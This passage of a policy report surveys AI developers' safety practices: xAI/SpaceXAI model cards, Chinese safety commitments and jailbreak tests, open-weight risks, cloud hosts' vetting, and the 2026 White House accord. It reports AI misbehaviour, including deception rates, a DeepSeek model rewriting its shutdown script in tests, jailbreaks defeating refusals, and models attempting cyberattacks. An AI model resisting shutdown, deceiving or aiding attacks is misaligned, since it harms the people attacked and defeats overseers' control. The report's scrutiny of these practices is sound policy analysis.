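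The leading companies' thresholds concern what a model can do, while xAI's 2025 thresholds concerned how it behaves. A model that refuses to help with a weapon can still be dangerous if a user gets around the refusal, or if someone steals the model and removes it. But xAI's numbers were easier to check than most of its rivals' thresholds. An outsider could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken the rule, which would be impossible under the June 2026 version.

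### Safety reporting inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in early 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceX had gone public and acquired the coding-tool maker Cursor by the time it released Grok 4.5 that July. The AI business has since called itself SpaceXAI and, by October, SpaceXSI.

The company now publishes its safety reports much sooner after launch. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is dated July 14, about six days after the launch. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, the day the company put the model on the European market, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

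The reports also cover more. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) still reused the refusal test from Grok 4. By August, SpaceXAI was also reporting tests that used long conversations to wear down the model's refusals, and had given unnamed outside evaluators a version without safeguards to test its hacking ability. It published some unfavourable results too. In one set of attempts to get around its safeguards, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help 3.9% of the time, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. This reporting looks more like real adoption than anything the company published in 2025.

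The card's claim that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge is hard to interpret, because the published framework states no such thresholds. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the experts' average, so an internal threshold would have to be very high for the claim to be true.

Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate of 1.9% can't be compared with Grok 4's 43% either, because SpaceXAI no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The change is reasonable, since a model playing a zoo's assistant may not be trying to deceive anyone, but it also makes the test easier to pass. According to the card, Grok 4.6 never complied with requests in the child-safety tests. But it produces only text, so this result doesn't show whether the company has fixed its image tool.

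OpenAI and Anthropic track automated AI research as a danger, but the card presents it mainly as a selling point. SpaceXAI used an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up its own chat service. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which the company now uses. SpaceXAI expects this kind of work to help it build more capable models, but its framework has no threshold for automated AI research.

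The company released Grok 4.7 in September with new safeguards. In *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, Deutscher (2026) reports the company's claim that the model set a record for blocking malicious requests on HackerBench, a test SpaceXAI designed itself.

Several pressures could explain the better reporting. The EU gained its enforcement powers on August 2, ten days before the Grok 4.6 card came out. SpaceX now has public shareholders, who could lose money in another scandal. In July, xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index, though the index's evidence predated the new framework and the summer's model cards.

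Business customers are another possible cause, because SpaceX has marketed its recent models mainly for coding and office work. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, in its AI model catalogue, warns buyers that Grok 4 was less aligned in Microsoft's tests than the other models it had evaluated and offered directly. Such a warning could reduce SpaceX's sales, but none of SpaceX's safety documents attributes a change to customer demand.

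## Chinese developers and open-weight models

Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made separate safety promises. Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, so even a careful developer has little control over how people use its model.

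### The December 2024 commitments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that this backing gives the promises particular weight. The alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company might treat a new pledge as advance notice of regulation.

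The first signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) also included Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot and StepFun, two other leading model developers, were not among them. Most of the signatories had not joined the Seoul commitments, although Singer reports that the summit's organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand. MLex (2025) reports that more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025.

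Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because the two sets are so similar and some of the wording is identical. The table compares the Chinese commitments with the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one on severe risks by the next summit | Set up a safety team and a process for managing risks |
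| Thresholds | Say when a risk would be intolerable, so that it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed the line | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | No such promise |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release, with attention to reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
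| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, users' data and infrastructure |
| Open-source release | No specific promise | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Transparency | Report on models and on how the company is keeping its promises, with more detail for governments | Disclose safety measures and models' abilities, limits and risks |

The Chinese companies thus left out the promise to hold back a dangerous model, potentially the most burdensome one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese promises are more thorough about data and infrastructure. They also address open-source release, though the "appropriate" measures they promise could mean almost anything.

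CAICT and its partners issued a slightly longer version in Shanghai in July 2025. This version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), added promises to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations and to cooperate internationally, but dropped a line about studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international AI safety discussions. That month CAICT, Ant Group and others also launched an initiative on open-source AI, which City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) describes as a call for safety standards and secure infrastructure.

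It is disputed whether DeepSeek stayed out of the second version of the promises. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls its absence conspicuous. A reader replied in a comment that the second version was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July how they were keeping the original promises.

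### What the companies publish

The companies have rarely published safety results for particular models, whatever they disclosed to CAICT. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

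The count begins two years before any developer had a safety framework, so it probably understates what the companies do now. They may also test models privately. Still, these figures suggest that publishing safety information was far from customary among Chinese developers, although an OpenAI researcher cited DeepSeek in 2025 as a company that customarily published it.

Safety frameworks were rarer still, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had none in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers did, however, find that Z.ai was more open than its Chinese peers and had built some safety research into its products, and that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

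The main exception was Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks and then tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Elmgren and colleagues note that the laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute and studied many of the same risks as British and American researchers. The methods had clearly reached China, but the companies releasing the most popular models had not yet publicly adopted them.

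### How well the safeguards work

Outside tests show that Chinese models have safeguards, but these are often easy to get around. In 2025, the American standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to defeat a model's restrictions. The model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

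DeepSeek's next generation did no better. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but attempts to get around its safeguards succeeded 98–100% of the time, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company that tested only with direct requests could have reported a perfect score.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had more mixed results. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the most capable open-weight one at the time. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even under a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese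 models did, but much more often than American ones. Z.ai had reported no results for the model's safeguards or hacking ability.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month later. In a joint British and American test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers gave it a simulated company network to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models available to the public managed six or seven.

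As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in how Chinese models look, but it also published findings that favour Z.ai. For example, none of the publicly known methods for hijacking AI agents worked on GLM-5.2. A bigger problem is that CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters that Z.ai might use on its website. This exaggerates the difference between the companies' services, but not the danger from GLM-5.2, since an attacker can also run it without filters.

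### Safeguards and open weights

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters on their servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get the filters and can alter the model to remove the trained refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as the least that a determined person could get out of GLM-5.2. The developer also can't repair or recall downloaded copies.

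Even if a Chinese company copied Anthropic's filters exactly, the filters would therefore protect only the people who use its own website. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with the company's filters on and 40% of the time without them, as in the version people download.

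An open-weight developer's most useful precautions come before release. It can test the model without its filters, assume that users will remove the refusals, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. Safety practice is more expensive for an open-weight developer in one respect, because a closed developer that finds a dangerous ability can add a filter and still sell access.

Open release also limits what the careful developers' safeguards can achieve. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. On those figures, a closed developer that keeps a dangerous ability away from attackers may delay their access to it by less than half a year, unless open-weight developers withhold it too.

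DeepSeek argues that open release speeds up research and economic innovation and lets outsiders inspect how models behave. Network defenders can run a downloaded model on their own machines, programmers can build safety tools with it, and a hospital or bank can use it without sending its records to anyone else. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how widely Chinese open models have spread around the world.

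The tests support the argument about inspection, because CAISI needed nobody's permission to download GLM-5.2 and publish its weaknesses, whereas outsiders usually examine closed models on terms set by the developer. The argument about defence seems strongest for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. People's vulnerability to a new virus can't be fixed as quickly. A model may also add little harm if an equally capable one is already available for download, though developers could use this reasoning to justify every release except the first at that level of capability.

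### Distillation

Abilities can also spread without safety practices. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. This can be much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

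When a company trains its model on another model's answers, whether the model learns caution as well as ability presumably depends on which answers the company collects. If it collects a million answers about programming and mathematics, few will be refusals, so its model will learn to program without learning what to refuse. The company could also ask dangerous questions and train on the refusals, but it would still lack the original developer's filters.

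The test results fit this account, since Chinese models are within months of American ones in ability but have much weaker safeguards. The results don't confirm it, because the tests can't show whether any of these models was distilled from an American one. The companies also do their own safety training, and could have done too little of it whether or not they copied anything. A proper test would distil the same model twice, once with its refusals in the training data and once without, and compare how well the two copies resist attacks.

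### Filing rules and standards

Chinese developers face much stronger legal pressure than their few published tests suggest. Since 2023, anyone offering a chatbot or image generator to the public in China has had to register it with the government, which American developers do not have to do. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compared the process to licensing.

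The tests for registration cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A model can give officially acceptable answers about politics and still help someone attack a power station. Developers use techniques such as filters and trained refusals both to control content and to prevent catastrophic misuse, so experience with one could help with the other. But companies have to test for dangerous abilities separately, and registration gives them little reason to do so.

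The Future of Life Institute's grades are consistent with this. For current harms, which includes privacy, watermarks and scores on safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba received a C− and Meta a D−. For risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek received an F. The institute attributed their overall ratings largely to Chinese regulation and described leaving extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity".

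The official standards have begun to cover more serious dangers. In September, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. The framework makes preventing loss of control a basic principle. It also calls innovation the first priority, and its stated aim is to build a consensus on good practice. The authorities had started work on a safety benchmark for large models in July, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the concerns behind it.

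In 2024, a major Communist Party meeting called for an "AI safety supervision system". But Elmgren and colleagues described CnAISDA, which was founded the following year, as more of a platform for engaging with other countries than a supervisor. The government could tighten supervision considerably by adding tests for dangerous abilities to the registration that companies must already complete before serving the public. It would still have to decide what to do about downloaded models. Registration applies to services, so it presumably does little to control a copy running on a computer abroad.

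### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a risk-management policy that sets conditions for releasing a model's weights. This is the most important change so far in any Chinese company's published practice. Five months earlier, the company had received an F for safety frameworks.

The company will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It will compare them separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, so a model that is mediocre overall could still face restrictions because of its hacking ability.

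| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

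Before DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it will test the model without the filters that run on its servers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also notes that approval for use on DeepSeek's website no longer counts as approval for download. The policy deals directly with the main problem of open weights, which most Western frameworks have less reason to address. DeepSeek also promises to keep the staff who evaluate models independent of those who release them, and to explain in each model's card which risks it assessed and why it released the model.

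The tiers depend on what other companies have released. For example, if the strongest open-weight model scores 40 on a test of hacking, the best closed model scores 70, and a new DeepSeek model scores 55, the new model is in L2 and needs the extra analysis. If Moonshot then releases the weights of a model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the analysis, though it is as dangerous as before. The least careful developer can therefore lower the standard for everyone else, and OpenAI's clause about its rivals has a similar effect.

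DeepSeek will also judge itself. It has set no numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law, products and operations. Outside experts take part only when the company thinks it necessary. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will strictly enforce rules like these when safety conflicts with profit.

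Several things could have prompted the policy. It uses red-line categories from a newer version of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which suggests that ideas from abroad reached DeepSeek partly through Chinese researchers, much as METR had carried them between American companies. Concordia AI's shutdown test had come out about a week before the policy. The European Union also uses the term "systemic risk", which appears in the policy's title, and the policy's four risk areas closely match the ones xAI took from the EU's code in June. China's cybersecurity standards committee had also warned about loss of control in September. The policy is therefore good evidence that safety frameworks can reach a laggard in another country, but weak evidence that another company's example was enough.

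It is also unclear how much DeepSeek will lose by following the policy. Keeping its best weights private would mean giving up some of the openness that made it popular, but it could also bring in money, since customers would have to pay DeepSeek to use the model. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has a model in L2 or L3 and a competitor is about to release the weights of a similar one.

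## Cloud hosts and customers as a check on AI developers

Under its policy, DeepSeek judges its own models, but other companies could judge them too. Microsoft sells access to DeepSeek's models and to Grok through its cloud service, Azure, and could refuse to carry a model that did badly in safety tests. Businesses and government agencies could refuse to use it, chip makers could refuse to supply its developer, and insurers could refuse to cover it. American car makers had this kind of power when they told their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, and so did the clothing buyers in Bangladesh.

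### Microsoft's tests of DeepSeek and Grok

According to its *Safety evaluations transparency note*, Microsoft evaluates the models it sells directly but not the others in its catalogue, which include Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face. It tells customers to run their own tests either way. A developer can therefore reach Azure's customers without passing a Microsoft safety test.

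The models Microsoft sells directly include DeepSeek's R1 and several versions of Grok. When Microsoft launched R1 on its platform, it said in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". It also turned on a filter for harmful content by default, which customers could turn off.

Microsoft sold a later version of R1, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, despite poor safety test results. Microsoft warns on the model's catalogue page that it and outside researchers had found R1 less aligned than other models. R1 was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks. Microsoft advises customers to consider hiding the model's written reasoning, which may be more harmful than its final answers. The new version was more capable than the old one, but Microsoft acknowledged when announcing it that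 the two scored about the same on safety.

Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4, which was released just after the scandal over Grok's antisemitic posts. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) cites a source who called some early test reports "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a private preview instead of offering the model to all its customers. It later opened Grok 4 to everyone, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reported. By then, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft and xAI had spent a month working on the model's safety.

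This is the best evidence that a cloud host's concerns can delay a less careful developer's product. Microsoft's concerns may also have encouraged xAI to publish its overdue model card, which appeared before Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all customers. But neither company has said that Microsoft's review led to the card, and xAI was under other pressures at the time. It is also unclear what the month of joint work changed. Microsoft still warned buyers that Grok 4 was less aligned than the other models it sold directly.

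Microsoft reached much the same verdict on three later models. In Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1*, *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* and *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, it described them as "less safe" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly, but it still offered all three. Grok Code Fast 1 was the model whose dishonesty rate had exceeded xAI's own limit.

The January 2026 scandal over sexualised images did not end the partnership either, since Grok 4.20 came out after it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem continued. Microsoft may have thought this irrelevant to an assistant it sells for research and coding.

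For Grok 4.1, Microsoft added a safety prompt, a set of instructions to the model that customers cannot disable. This is stricter than a filter that customers can switch off, but a model that is easy to jailbreak may not follow the instructions. The prompt protects only people who use Grok through Azure.

Microsoft's public warnings deal mainly with hateful, sexual and violent content and with jailbreaks. The testing tool it gives customers checks for similar problems. One AI model attacks the customer's application, and another labels the answers for problems such as hate speech, self-harm and copied song lyrics. A company putting a chatbot on its website has reason to worry about these problems, but the tool doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a virus or automate AI research. Microsoft may test for such dangers without publishing the results.

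The warnings are still useful because a buyer comparing models on Azure can see that Microsoft's own testers judged Grok less favorably. Most sellers would disclose less about a product they offer. But Microsoft doesn't appear to publish a score that would exclude a model from Azure, and none of these findings kept a model out.

### Customers that pay the developer nothing

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. In November, the committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported that companies were adopting open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. They added that no American developer offered an open-weight model at the price and performance customers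 wanted.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures that two of the companies gave the committees. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One helps with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thought replacing one could take six months.

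Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. They therefore lack a buyer's main source of power, since Airbnb, for example, has no contract with Alibaba to cancel. Alibaba presumably gains something when a well-known company uses its models, but much less than a car-parts factory gains from selling to Ford.

That could change. The chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that has to negotiate a price could also ask for safety tests. By then, however, it may have built the model into its products, and its threat to leave won't be very convincing if switching would take six months.

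Business customers also have little reason to ask about the most serious dangers. Airbnb would suffer if its assistant insulted guests or invented a refund policy, so it has reason to test for that, but it loses nothing if a criminal downloads the same model and uses it to attack a hospital. Car makers may have enforced their quality standards more strictly than their environmental ones for the same reason.

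In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicts that buyers such as companies and utilities will "as always" ignore security and safety to save money up front.

### Security objections and safety objections

The chairs want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is one of 12 recommendations and is not yet law. Their case for it mixes security objections, about what the Chinese government or a Chinese company might do to American users, with safety objections, about what the models could do no matter who uses them.

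| Objection | Kind | Would it apply to a similar American model? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' data could go to China | Security | No | Running the model on American servers, as Airbnb does |
| American firms could become dependent on developers that answer to Beijing | Security | No | A competitive American model |
| Attackers can remove the safeguards and use the model for hacking | Safety | Yes | Testing before release, and withholding dangerous weights |

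The safety objection is serious. The chairs cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The chairs also point to South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within days, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

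A ban on using Chinese models in federal contracts would do little about this, because the attackers are not federal contractors. It would also give developers no reason to become more careful, because it depends on where a model comes from. DeepSeek could follow its new policy on releasing weights perfectly and still be barred, while an American developer with no safety framework could keep selling to the government. The proposal may still be sensible as protection against dependence.

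To affect safety practice, a government buyer would have to set a condition that any developer could meet, such as publishing tests for dangerous abilities before release. Two of the chairs' other recommendations could help. Systematic evaluation of Chinese models could cover dangerous abilities as well as hidden behaviour. An AI bill of materials would list the models inside a product. Buyers may not otherwise know whose model they are using, because developers can rename and adapt a downloaded model and build it into other software.

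### Chip sellers, insurers and auditors

Chip sellers could in principle do more than customers, because a developer can't train a large model without chips. The US government already uses this power for security purposes. Zhipu, for instance, is on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to it. But chip sellers have little commercial reason to impose their own safety conditions, since every company that trains or runs a model is a potential customer.

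Nvidia perhaps has more power than any other company to slow a careless open-weight developer, but in July 2026 it organised an open letter against possible government limits on open-weight models. Masnick describes the letter in *ai safety*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed it some days late, and Anthropic had not signed when Masnick wrote. Masnick also opposes such limits, and there are good arguments for open release.

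Insurers have a more direct interest in safety, because they pay for accidents. In nuclear power, they charged owners less for well-rated plants. But if a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $50 million of damage or $50 billion. It will therefore worry more about common, moderate losses, such as those from a business chatbot giving bad advice, than about a rare catastrophe.

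Unlike American nuclear operators, AI developers also don't have to help pay for one another's accidents. A developer that finds an insurer's conditions too strict can look for another insurer, as West Fertilizer did, or go without cover if no law or customer requires it.

Certification has the same weakness in AI as it had in manufacturing. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI counterpart of ISO 14001, sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify compliance. Business buyers can easily ask for the certificate, but the standard does not set a level of dangerous capability above which a developer must withhold a model.

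### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A safety requirement on the company that adapts or sells a model could lead the original developer to do less to make it safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, and can make it safer but not less safe. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

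Both companies care only about profit, and the developer can predict what the specialist will do. If a company doubles its contribution to making the product safer, its cost quadruples. Any company that sells the product must obey the law.

Suppose a product's revenue equals its safety level, and two companies split that revenue equally. A company that adds x to the safety level pays x². Without any rule, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that the extra cost is more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

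Now the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The product was already at 0.5, but the rule lowers it to 0.4 because the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole amount. The developer's half of the revenue is then 0.2, which is more than its old profit of 0.1875. The specialist spends 0.16 and also receives 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business.

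This trick would have failed before the rule, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 on its own, leaving the developer with a profit of 0.125. The next table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
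| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The damage comes from rules slightly weaker than what the companies would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, such a rule exists for any division of revenue that gives each company a share. In the last row, both companies also make more profit than they would without a rule, 0.25 each. They couldn't achieve this with an informal promise, because the specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it agreed to.

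This result comes from a hypothetical market, and two of its assumptions fit frontier AI badly. The first is that the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out. Microsoft can put a filter in front of Grok, but no cloud host can add a safeguard to weights that an attacker has already downloaded. The second is that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company in this simple version would add any without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it. The House chairs' account of why companies choose Chinese models suggests that many buyers pay for other things.

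The result is more relevant to ordinary harms, which customers do notice. Microsoft's filter and required prompt might give xAI less reason to fix the same problems itself. There is no evidence that this has happened, and xAI's safety reports became fuller while Microsoft was selling xAI's models.

### Why hosts have less power than factory buyers

Microsoft has repeatedly published an unfavourable assessment of Grok and then sold the next version. This resembles Gap's treatment of its suppliers before mid-2016, when factories rarely lost orders over failing grades and the grades changed little. Microsoft's assessments compare Grok with other models, so Grok could have become safer and still ranked below them, but xAI has not had to match those models to stay on Azure.

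Suppliers also responded more when they depended on the buyer. xAI trained Grok 4 on its own supercomputer, Colossus, and reaches users directly through X. DeepSeek publishes its weights, which any company with enough chips can host. Cloud companies have far more power over developers that rent computers from them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among those that need the pressure least.

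Hosts have an advantage over factory buyers because they can check for themselves. The clothing buyers in Bangladesh relied partly on records that some factories had falsified. Microsoft runs the same model that its customers use, so it can test the model as often as it likes without relying on the developer's records. A developer can't fake the results of those tests as easily as a factory can falsify its records, though the tests could still miss problems in a model that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

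If the big cloud companies all set the same condition, it would therefore be fairly easy to check, and it would matter most to a closed developer that wants business customers, as SpaceX now does. The clothing buyers did something similar when 29 of them agreed to suspend the same factories. Cloud companies would lose sales to rivals that did not join, and competition law might limit how far they could act together. Even then, they could only refuse to host an unsafe open-weight model, and people could still run it on other computers.

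## The 2026 White House accord and the laws that require safety frameworks

Cloud hosts and customers have mostly let AI developers set their own safety standards, but governments can demand more. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord on how the companies will check their own models. By then, laws in California and the European Union required the largest developers to have safety frameworks, and New York had passed such a law that takes effect in January 2027.

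### Four promises and six signatures

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company promised to use internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to give the staff in charge enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. Each also promised to have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work and a board committee review the results.

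The promise about staff authority addresses a real problem. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

Some of the promises repeated what companies were already doing or had said they would do, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out. Anthropic, for example, already had a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The accord should therefore matter more for companies that had done less. xAI's framework lost its section on outside review in June, and Nvidia's has no thresholds for dangerous abilities. If SpaceX hires a capable auditor and acts on the findings, a laggard will have adopted an important practice, though at the request of a president whose government is one of its biggest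 customers.

None of the four promises requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, as the Seoul commitments did in 2024.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Stan's *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Their reasons are unclear, but they probably don't object to voluntary commitments in general. Both had made the 2023 pledges and published safety frameworks, and Microsoft signed a similar document in Paris six weeks later.

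Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pitched the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026) also traces the accord to that dinner, held the week before the signing. Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls to slow AI development, which may help explain why the accord covers audits but includes little about when to stop development.

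### Deadlines without penalties

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". He then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force started work in mid-October with a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

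The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on some, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
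| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last of these is only a goal. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then.

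Each company hires its own auditor, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord does not name any auditors. Members of Responsible Care also chose their own auditors, and the audits had no measurable benefit.

The standards are also internal, so the six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets of rules. A company with lax rules could pass its audit by following them. Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover.

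The auditors' reports will go to the companies' boards, and none of the deadlines requires a company to publish them. Audits also have no completion date, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still be arguing about access to its models the following summer without missing a deadline.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and its chairman helps lead the task force. A company that lied about its audit might therefore still face legal trouble. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the commission.

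### What a voluntary pledge needs in order to work

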